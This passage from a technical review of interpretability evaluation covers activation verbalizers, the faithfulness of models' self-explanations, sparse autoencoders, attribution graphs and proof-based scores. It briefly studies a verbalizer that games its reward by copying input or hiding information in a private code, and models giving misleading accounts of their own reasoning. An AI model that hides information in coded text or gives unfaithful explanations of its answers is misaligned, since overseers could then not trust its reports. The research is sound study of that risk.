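3. A program calculates the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this distance. It also rewards the verbalizer, through reinforcement learning, for texts that lead to a small distance.

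The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If the verbalizer always wrote the same empty phrase, the reconstructor could do no better than return $\bar{h}$, and the score would be 0. A text scores higher only by helping to distinguish this activation from others, so the method rewards content directly.

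Without further training, the copies wrote nonsense because the verbalizer had never seen an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of texts, which gave a score of about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 0.6–0.8. During the same training, the explanations of three Claude models also got better at revealing information that the researchers had reason to expect in the activations. Some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on one classification test. The researchers add that a language model given the full prompt would probably do well on all these tests, so the tests don't show that the explanations are more useful than the prompt.

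The verbalizer could also get a high score without explaining anything, by copying out the input. The reconstructor contains the model's own early layers, so it could recompute the activation from the copy. A reader who already had the prompt would learn nothing. The explanations sometimes quote the input, but the verbalizer can't copy everything because the explanations are under 500 tokens and the inputs in training were longer.

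Another danger is that explanations carry information in a private code, like the single pixel whose position let a predictor identify the digit. In early runs without the summaries, some explanations turned into garbled text even as the score rose. To look for subtler codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the finished explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information doesn't depend on exact wording or order. But these changes wouldn't remove a code that depends on which facts the text mentions.

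### True themes and false details

The explanations often contain plainly false claims about the input. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation included the false claim that the text mentioned a source called *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulations.

The training reward does little to prevent false details. Suppose an activation shows that a passage is about one of four Korean kings, but not which one. The verbalizer could write "a Korean king" or name one of the four at random. The reconstructor would learn to treat any of the names as "one of these four", so both texts would get the same reward, even though the name would be wrong three times out of four. If the activation contained a weak clue about which king it was, naming the most likely one would get a higher reward than the vague phrase, even if the name were usually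 wrong.

To study the errors, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from explanations of Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the input. Claims about broad themes, such as "historical records of the Joseon dynasty", were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were still related to the input's subject.

The researchers also tried two ways of telling true claims from false ones without reading the input. The first was to delete a claim and measure how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and among false claims, deleting a relevant one hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. But these differences were noisy, so the test is unreliable for any single claim. The second was to compare explanations for the last ten tokens of a passage. Claims that appeared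 at several tokens were more likely to be true.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved, so a higher reconstruction score doesn't mean a more truthful text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage confabulation. The opening summaries may contribute to the false claims, because the prompt asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. The researchers acknowledge that this prompt introduces unknown biases.

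All these checks concern claims about the input. Claims about what the model plans or believes are harder to test, and people want them most. In one case, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break suggested that it planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation and made matching changes elsewhere in it. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. When they added enough of it, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house", though the intervention succeeded only about half the time.

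The edited text contained the word "mouse", so it may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt indicated a reward for even numbers, and the model usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and adding the resulting difference to the activation made odd answers much more common. A random change of the same kind had less effect. This is better evidence that the explanation identified something the model used, but the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

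The verbalizer is itself a large language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading its output for themes and using other methods to check the hypotheses it suggests.

### Models' explanations of their own answers

Language models can also explain their own answers when a user asks. The explanation may be plausible without describing how the model reached the answer, and nobody can check this by comparing the explanation with the input. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next.

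For each question, the observer, which is another language model, sees the original answer and a related question. It predicts the answer to the related question once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the observer's accuracies without and with explanations, the normalized simulatability gain is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is $0.06/0.20 = 30\%$, so they remove 30% of the observer's errors. An empty explanation, or a tautology such as "I answered yes because the answer is yes", gives the observer no reason to change its predictions, so apart from chance variation, $A_1$ equals $A_0$ and the gain is 0. A misleading explanation can make the gain negative.

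Related questions have to be chosen carefully. If they differ too little, they won't test how the model combines several factors. Random edits can also produce patients who make no medical sense. Questions that differ too much may test the observer's general knowledge. In one earlier example, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the observer has to predict how it will compare a pea with a dollar bill. The explanation can't help an observer who doesn't know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

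Mayne and colleagues used real cases that differed from the original in at most two features. They took 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and averaged the results over five observers.

Explanations from every model raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger Qwen models gave more helpful explanations, but there was no clear trend with size among the proprietary models.

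An explanation might help just by drawing the observer's attention to sensible medical or financial considerations. To check this, Mayne and colleagues also gave observers explanations from other models that had reached the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

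Despite the average gain, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation in 5–15% of cases. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Such failures didn't mostly involve protected characteristics, however. In income prediction, changes in education made a misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changes in sex, race or age made little difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant facts.

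### Right predictions from a wrong reason

A positive gain doesn't prove that the stated reason is the real one. Suppose a loan model uses only income, but its explanations cite only repayment history, so they are false for every applicant. Among 100 similar applicants, 80 either pass both checks or fail both, and 20 pass just one. An observer who trusts the explanations will predict the decision correctly for the 80 and wrongly for the 20. If the observer would have predicted only 70 correctly without them, the normalized gain is $10/30$, or 33%, which is close to the best result in the study.

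Using real cases makes the test more realistic, but it also preserves the correlations that let an observer predict well from a false reason. Even if every reason in an explanation is wrong, it can still be useful if it describes a case as borderline, because the observer learns that a small change may reverse the model's answer.

The test can also undervalue true explanations. If a model relies on exactly the factors the observer expected, even a perfectly faithful explanation won't change the observer's predictions, so its gain is 0. This fits the idea that informativeness depends on what the reader already knows, but it means that a gain of 0 doesn't show that an explanation is false. If a model's answers vary from one run to the next, no explanation can remove all the observer's errors.

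To test whether a model's stated reason or a rival reason better explains its answers, researchers need related questions on which the two reasons predict different answers. Swapping the men and women in the GPT-5.2 test produced such questions. In the loan example, the two reasons predict different answers for the 20 applicants who pass only one check. The observer's accuracy on these applicants is 0%, which can't be seen from the overall gain of 33%.

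## Learned features and the part of the model they leave unexplained

According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons respond to several unrelated things because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept across many neurons. Many researchers therefore train a second network to find units that are easier to describe, called features. Features rarely reproduce the original signals exactly, so an explanation built from them leaves part of those signals unexplained.

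### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the signals at one point in a network as a sum of a few features from a long list. Let $h$ be the list of numbers at that point. An encoder gives each feature $i$ a strength $z_i \ge 0$, which is usually zero. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction $d_i$ by its strength and adds up the results:

$$\hat{h} = \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

In the classic version, training minimises

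$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises active features. Researchers usually fix the length of every $d_i$ at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. Raising $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a larger error. The penalty also makes the remaining strengths too small, so some newer versions drop it and keep the $k$ strongest features.

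*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) gives the example of an autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2, where $h$ has 768 numbers. The autoencoder has 25,000 features, about 65 of which are active on each token, and explains 93% of the variance.

The error and the number of active features each mean little alone, because allowing more active features lowers the error. A longer list of features can also achieve the same error with fewer of them active. In the extreme case, a list with one feature for every signal in the data can reproduce each signal perfectly with a single active feature. Researchers therefore train many autoencoders and plot error against the number of active features. The best results form a frontier, along which reducing one increases the other.

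Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, in *Cross-Layer TopK*. A transcoder reproduces an MLP's output from its input, and a cross-layer transcoder lets each feature also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs. For the language model Qwen3-8B, doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features reduced it by about 9%. If those trends continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features, or about 200 times as many active ones.

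Zhuo and colleagues' best transcoder left 27% of the variance unexplained on average, but the share varied widely between layers. When they allowed the same number of active features in every layer, the unexplained share was 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in some middle ones.

### Converting lost accuracy into training compute

Reconstruction error counts every part of a signal equally, whether or not the network uses it. Researchers therefore also replace $h$ with $\hat{h}$, run the rest of the network, and measure its loss in predicting the next token. They often report the result as the loss recovered, as in causal scrubbing, but here 0% is the loss when the signal is set to zero. Setting a whole layer's signal to zero can ruin a language model's predictions, so this baseline is also very easy to beat.

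Training compute gives a better sense of the damage. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 12 after ablation, and suppose that for models of its type

$$L \propto C^{-0.05},$$

where $C$ is the training compute. A model whose loss is 10% higher then performs like one trained with $1.1^{-20} \approx 15\%$ of the compute.

| Loss with features in place | Loss recovered | Equivalent training compute |
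|---|---|---|
| 2.02 | 99.8% | 82% |
| 2.05 | 99.5% | 61% |
| 2.20 | 98% | 15% |
| 2.50 | 95% | 1% |

Tigges and colleagues found that ablating weak neuron activations raised loss by 2.9%. By the same conversion, and with the exponent assumed here, that is equivalent to training with about 56% of the compute. An exponent of 0.1 would give 75%, so the conversion needs a scaling law measured on similar models. It also doesn't show which abilities got worse.

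### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used features to trace how a model reaches its answer to a particular prompt. They first replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features. This replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest prompts by including only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

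To study one prompt, they built a local replacement model that also includes the transcoder's errors on that prompt. If $y$ is an MLP's real output and $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's version, then

$$y = \hat{y} + e, \qquad e = y - \hat{y}.$$

They also kept the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and the rescaling steps the same as in the original run. The local replacement model then matches the original exactly, but, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, only on that prompt.

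An attribution graph shows how this local model works. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors $e$ and the possible next tokens. Its edges show how much one node directly contributes to another. Error nodes have only outgoing edges, so a reader can see what an error affected but not what produced it.

The exact match is no evidence that the features are any good, because $y = \hat{y} + e$ holds for any $\hat{y}$. A transcoder with no features would give $\hat{y} = 0$ and $e = y$. The local model would still be exact, but the error nodes would supply all of the MLPs' output.

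### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of a graph depends on errors. They take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these rescaled edges, then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

gives the total influence of each node on every other along paths of any length.

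The completeness score is the share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over all nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt without reaching an error node.

For example, suppose the output gets 90% of its input from feature F, F gets 90% from feature G, and G gets 90% from the prompt, with error nodes supplying the other 10% at each step. The completeness score is 0.9, but the replacement score is only $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, because the errors compound over the three steps.

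Zhuo and colleagues compared several transcoders on the same 100 prompts.

| How the transcoder limits active features | Active per token | Variance unexplained | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total, shared freely among layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |
| Same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| Penalty during training | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |

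The last transcoder has the largest reconstruction error but not the lowest scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its replacement score to its larger number of active features, which provide more paths. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a graph with every MLP neuron gets a perfect replacement score of 1. Researchers should therefore compare scores at equal numbers of active features.

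Shorter paths also help, because they leave fewer steps at which errors can enter. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a cross-layer transcoder and a set of separate transcoders for each layer had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but much further apart replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37).

But shorter paths may be less faithful. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from the separate transcoders showed a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthen one another across layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into features in the first layer, so its graph couldn't show this interaction. If the original model uses this interaction, the simpler graph leaves out part of the mechanism, and the omission doesn't appear as an error.

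### Why the errors should stay in the graph

The error nodes show readers where the explanation is incomplete. If researchers deleted them and rescaled the remaining edges, the chain from the prompt through G and F would appear to explain the output completely.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example of a graph that explains almost nothing. A user asks for malware in deliberately garbled text, and the model refuses. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the garbled words are error nodes, so the graph shows that an explanation is missing, but nobody can use it to trace what activated the features behind the refusal.

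Researchers can account for the features they leave out in the same way. Full graphs are too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential nodes and count them as errors when they recalculate the scores. For one prompt about an acronym, the trade-off was:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Error nodes don't capture everything the graph leaves out. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it, because the method treats attention patterns as fixed. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this limitation made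 their graphs "essentially useless". Neither score reflects the problem, because both count influence as explained even when it passes through attention patterns that the graph doesn't explain.

The scores also don't measure whether the original model uses the mechanism in the graph. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to features in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew over later layers, so the graphs are more reliable for nearby effects than for long chains of effects.

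### Choosing features by counting bits

Longer lists of features reduce the error, but they can make each feature narrower. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. Penalties on active features encourage this narrowing, which is known as feature splitting.

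Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing the autoencoder with the shortest description instead. They imagine sending the network's signals to a friend in two parts: the strengths of the active features for each token, and the decoder that turns these strengths back into signals. The friend needs the decoder only once, so its cost hardly matters when there are many tokens. If $L_0$ of $D$ features are active and each strength takes $b$ bits, the message for one token needs at most about

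$$L_0\,(b + \log_2 D)$$

bits, where $\log_2 D$ is the cost of identifying one feature. With $b = 7$, the GPT-2 autoencoder compares as follows with two extremes:

| What the friend receives for each token | Active features | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 65 features from a list of 25,000 | 65 | 1,405 |
| The original 768 numbers | 768 | 5,376 |
| One feature from a list with an entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 2,006 |

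(Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because they multiplied 7 by $\log_2 D$ instead of adding it. The autoencoder has the shortest message either way.)

The comparison is biased towards the autoencoder because its encoding loses 7% of the variance, while the other two lose none. To choose between autoencoders, Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore set a maximum error and look for the shortest message that stays within it. If the maximum is too high, the shortest message contains no features and takes 0 bits.

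An experiment on images of handwritten digits compared autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. When many features were active, the features were small fragments or dots. When few were active, they resembled whole digits from the training data. The shortest descriptions came from features that looked like pen strokes and could be reused in several digits.

Counting bits can also discourage an autoencoder from splitting features unnecessarily. Suppose features A and B are independent and each active 10% of the time. An autoencoder could replace them with three features, one for A alone, one for B alone, and one for both together. The average number of active features would fall from 0.20 to 0.19, but the average message would grow from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. If A and B were always active together, a single combined feature would be enough, and the average message would shrink to 0.469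 bits.

A short message, such as a zip file, can still be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that people can understand each feature separately and combine the features' explanations by adding them. An ordinary autoencoder meets the mathematical part of this requirement because its decoder adds directions, but people still have to find out what each direction means.

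### Dividing the weights into mechanisms

Autoencoders describe the signals a network produces rather than the weights that produce them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, instead divide the weights themselves. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes the full set of weights $\theta$ as a sum of components:

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C.$$

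Each component can include weights from any part of the network, and the method tries to meet three demands:

- **Faithful:** the components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimal:** as few components as possible reproduce the network's output on any given input.
- **Simple:** each component uses as little of the network's machinery as possible.

This kind of faithfulness is stricter than a circuit's, because different weights can produce the same outputs. The other two demands come from minimising the description length for each input,

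$$\sum_{c\ \text{active}} \left( \log_2 C + \alpha \sum_{\ell} \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,\ell}) \right).$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to identify a component. The second measures the component's complexity as $\alpha$ bits for each independent direction its weights act on in each layer $\ell$. The number of these directions in a layer is the rank of the weights there. Training can't minimise this formula directly, so Braun and colleagues use approximations. For each input, they estimate which components matter most and train those few to reproduce the network's output.

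They tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One network compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. The method found one component for each input. The components pointed in almost exactly the expected directions (average cosine similarity 0.998), but their weights were about 11% too small.

Another network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. The method found components for the individual functions, although some also computed part of a second function. Ablating half the components had little effect if the ones for the current input were kept, but caused much larger errors if they were removed. The results were less clean when Braun and colleagues divided the neurons between two layers. They consider the method suitable only for toy models so far, because it takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to its settings.

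The demand for an exact sum has the same weakness as the local replacement model. Someone could choose $P_1$ to $P_{C-1}$ from unrelated networks that happen to do the same tasks, and then define the last component as

$$P_C = \theta - (P_1 + \dots + P_{C-1}).$$

The sum would be exact, and one component might be enough for each input, but none of the components would have to correspond to a mechanism in the original network. To rule this out, Braun and colleagues require that the network's output stay the same when any combination of inactive components is partly or fully removed. The last component would fail this requirement, because removing only some of the others would leave it cancelling weights that were no longer there. Testing every combination would take too long, so the method only estimates whether the requirement is met.

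Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published a successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, later in 2025.

### When the code decides the answer

In Braun and colleagues' formula, the value of $\alpha$ determines how many mechanisms a network appears to have. Suppose a network is split into 1,024 components, so identifying one takes 10 bits, and two rank-one components are often active together. If $\alpha = 10$, merging the two shortens the description when both are active on more than half of the inputs that use either. If $\alpha = 30$, both must be active on more than three quarters of those inputs. At $\alpha = 0$, all the components merge into the original network, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, every component splits into rank-one pieces.

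Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, separate the cost of describing a network's parts from the cost of understanding them. Their compositional description length is

$$L = \underbrace{L(\text{wiring}) + \sum_{\text{parts}} L(\text{part})}_{\text{representation}} + L(\text{interpretation}),$$

where the last term is the cost of translating the parts into terms a particular reader understands. They also require the explanation of each part to be detailed enough to reconstruct what that part does, within a chosen error. This rules out true but empty labels such as "a mathematical function".

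The example is a small hand-designed classifier that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 inputs. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each part or connection takes 16.

| Description | Parts and connections | Weights | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour paths share a part | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Separate animal and colour paths | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The separate paths have the shortest description and are arguably the easiest to understand. Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact number of bits matters less than which description is shorter, but that can also depend on how many bits the code uses for each part or connection. If each took 80 bits instead of 16, the single block would have a shorter description than the separate paths, at 2,288 bits compared with 2,320. The separate paths would still have a shorter description than the version with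 a shared part, because they use fewer weights and connections. This second comparison is more convincing because it gives the same answer under any reasonable code.

The number of bits needed also depends on what the reader already has. The GPT-2 autoencoder's 1,405 bits per token don't include the decoder, which would be sent only once. At 8 bits per number, sending its 25,000 directions would take about 154 million bits, and the shorter messages would save that many only after about 39,000 tokens. If the reader already had the decoder, the messages would save bits from the first token. In both cases, the reader would have the directions as lists of numbers without knowing what they meant.

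That last problem belongs in the interpretation term, which Gauderis and colleagues don't calculate for their classifier. They assume that separating the paths makes the classifier no harder to understand. In general, they suggest using a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people are likely to understand more easily, such as those with few connections. Minimising the bits then improves understanding only if that guess is right, which researchers would have to test on readers.

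## Scoring accuracy and content together with proofs and bits

A proof about a model can test an explanation's accuracy and content together. Suppose someone wants to prove that a model answers at least 95% of questions correctly, without running it on every question. They need an explanation of how the model works. A vague explanation won't support a conclusion as strong as 95%, and if the explanation is wrong about the model, the calculations won't confirm it.

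Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP, and the models average 99.92% accuracy.

Each theorem states that a model's accuracy over all possible sequences is at least some number $b$. The proof consists of a program that calculates $b$ from the model's weights and an argument that $b$ never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short and applies to every model, so the length of the proof is essentially the number of arithmetic operations in the program. A good proof is short and has a tight bound, meaning that $b$ is close to the true accuracy.

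It is easy to get either a tight bound or a short proof alone. Running the model on all $64^4$ sequences, about 16.8 million, gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof very long. Stating that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no calculation but gives no information about the model. In *40*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Gross describes a baseline between these extremes, in which running an accurate model on half of the sequences proves that it is at least about 50% accurate. An explanation gets credit only if it proves a higher accuracy than this baseline does with a proof of the same length.

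### From a mechanism to a shorter proof

Gross and colleagues first worked out the mechanism using ordinary methods. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

One proof uses little more than dividing the model into an attention pattern, a copying step and a direct path from the last number to the output. An attention head outputs a weighted average, so for the sequence 5, 12, 60, 33 it is roughly enough to check simpler sequences that contain only the maximum, the last number and one of the others, such as 5, 5, 60, 33 and 12, 12, 60, 33. If the model answers 60 for all of these, it must also answer 60 for the original. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power, so Gross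 and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

They also wrote 100 subcubic proofs, for a total of 102 strategies. These proofs use the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size. They treat all numbers well below the maximum as a group and assume the worst member of the group is present.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
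| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Subcubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Subcubic, with cruder bounds on sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |
| Subcubic, with further shortcuts for attention and the direct path | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% | $2^{13}$ |

By these figures, running the model on about four sequences would take as many operations as the cubic proof, but would prove almost nothing. The proof's advantage grows with sequence length. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, checking every sequence would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the cubic proof guarantees 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes.

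The unexplained dimension counts the numbers that someone would still have to look up to know the model's behaviour, if the structure assumed in the proof is right. With no explanation, they would need 64 output scores for each of $64^4$ sequences, which is $64^5 = 2^{30}$ numbers. The cubic proof replaces these with three 64-by-64 tables and two small tables for positions, which together contain 12,800 numbers, or about $2^{14}$. The unexplained dimension measures content because each structural assumption rules out all the functions that don't fit it. The tightness of the bound separately tests whether the assumptions are true of the model.

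This test works only if the proofs are of similar length. Across all the strategies, proofs that use more understanding establish lower accuracies because they are shorter and lose more detail. Among proofs of the same kind, the pattern reverses. Some subcubic proofs assume that the attention table contains a single simple pattern, and their bounds were tighter for models that fit this assumption more closely. The relationship was loose, accounting for 41% of the variation in the bounds in the clearest case.

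Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can use proofs to evaluate mechanistic explanations found by any other method. But a proof gives two numbers, its length and the tightness of its bound, and the method doesn't determine how much tightness to give up for a shorter proof. The theorem also covers only accuracy. The cubic proof doesn't establish whether the model is right on up to 4.7% of sequences, nearly 800,000, or what the model does when it is wrong.

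### Why small errors add up

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a pessimal ablation, which in effect sets the unexplained parts of a network to whatever values would do the most harm. A proof is much stricter than an ordinary ablation because it must allow for the possibility that many small errors add up, even if they cancel in practice.

Suppose a network adds 100 terms, each randomly 1 or −1. The total is typically about 10 in size, but someone who knows only the size of each term can't rule out a total of 100. After three successive layers of such sums, the typical error is about 1,000 and the worst case is a million.

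Something similar happened with the attention scores, which come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, and what remained looked like noise. In one model, multiplying the four remainders showed that they change the gap between two scores by less than 1.85. That is harmless, since increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 7 on the same scale. But this multiplication takes too much computation for the shortest proofs. A standard bound that uses only the overall size of each remainder allows a change of 2,732, several times the difference between the scores of 0 and 63. A cleverer method lowered the bound to 5.67, and a version of it with fewer operations gave 97.

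Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why errors fail to build up. If so, researchers may understand everything the model does and still get a loose bound, because they can't prove with little computation that the rest is noise. Gross told Filan about projects that try to fix this by fine-tuning networks to suppress the noise, but some of it comes from circuits that do useful work on other inputs, so researchers can't simply remove them.

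### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the project, thinks provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, it argues that even mathematicians often cannot prove a lack of structure. For instance, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, though 1/10 is the obvious estimate because no one has found a pattern favouring any digit.

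A heuristic explanation applies the same kind of reasoning to a network. It lists the known structure, treats everything else as random, and gives a best estimate. Researchers who study circuits already do this informally. If they find a neuron that detects curves and feeds a later curve detector, they assume that no other neuron cancels its signal unless they have seen one that does.

The centre's heuristic explanation of the number-finding model follows roughly the same analysis as the cubic proof, but it estimates the error terms instead of assuming the worst case. Its estimates are much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved bounds are. However, unnoticed structure can make the estimate too high or too low, while a proved bound of 70% stays true whatever anyone discovers later.

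Since a heuristic explanation isn't a proof, the centre needed another way to measure how good it is. It calls its method surprise accounting:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first term counts the coincidences in the explanation, or equivalently its free parameters. The second measures how surprising the behaviour still is to someone who accepts the explanation. These terms correspond to proof length and tightness, but both are in bits, so they can be added. The formula is $\log_2(1/p)$, as it is for the content of a statement.

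### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

The centre illustrates the method with a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. This is unrelated to the circuits that researchers look for in language models. Eight inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, each with seven AND or OR gates, and a final gate combines the two halves. Some of the connections also have NOT gates. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all $2^8 = 256$ possible combinations of input values.

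With no explanation, each output could equally well have been TRUE or FALSE. The explanation costs 0 bits and leaves 256.

Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is $256 \log_2(1/0.75) \approx 106.25$ bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each connection in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. In the layer next to the inputs, exactly one connection in every pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, so specifying the NOT gates takes 15 more bits.

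Because of this pattern, the two halves tend to disagree. Partner connections next to the inputs always carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. If the gates they feed have different types, the outputs are opposite too. If the gates have the same type, the correlation disappears on average. Someone who hasn't noticed a pattern in the gate types therefore expects the correlation to halve at each of the three layers, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. The chance that both halves are FALSE falls from 0.25 to 0.21875, and the chance of TRUE rises to 0.78125. That leaves $256 \log_2(1/0.78125) \approx 91.17$ bits.

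Finally, every AND gate in the top half has an OR gate as its partner, and vice versa. Stating this takes 7 bits, one for each of the seven pairs. By De Morgan's laws, which describe how NOT turns AND into OR, the bottom half is therefore the negation of the top half. Either a statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains.

| What the explanation includes | Its own surprise | Surprise left | Total (bits) |
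|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR gate and NOT pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Final OR gate, NOT pattern and AND–OR pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Alone, the NOT pattern saves barely more bits than it adds, and it becomes valuable only once the gate pattern is added too. The gate pattern alone would be even worse, because it would add 7 bits without changing the expected outputs, for a total of 114.25. A search that keeps only individually useful claims could therefore miss the best explanation.

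### Saying too little and saying too much

An explanation with no content leaves all 256 bits in the second term. Listing all 256 outputs moves those bits into the first term, so neither explanation gets any credit.

Describing the entire circuit also says too much. The circuit has 15 gates that can each be AND or OR, and 30 connections that can each have a NOT gate, so a full description takes 45 bits. A reader who can work out every output from that description has no surprise left, but the total is still 22 bits higher than for the best explanation because the description includes choices that don't matter. The top half could have been almost anything, as long as the bottom half was its negation.

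A list can be the best explanation available. Suppose a network has memorised the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a lookup table of the answers takes 1,000 bits. Someone proposes a rule that takes 50 bits to state.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise left | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Rule that is right for 90% of answers | 50 | 469 | 519 |
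| Rule that is right for 55% of answers | 50 | 993 | 1,043 |

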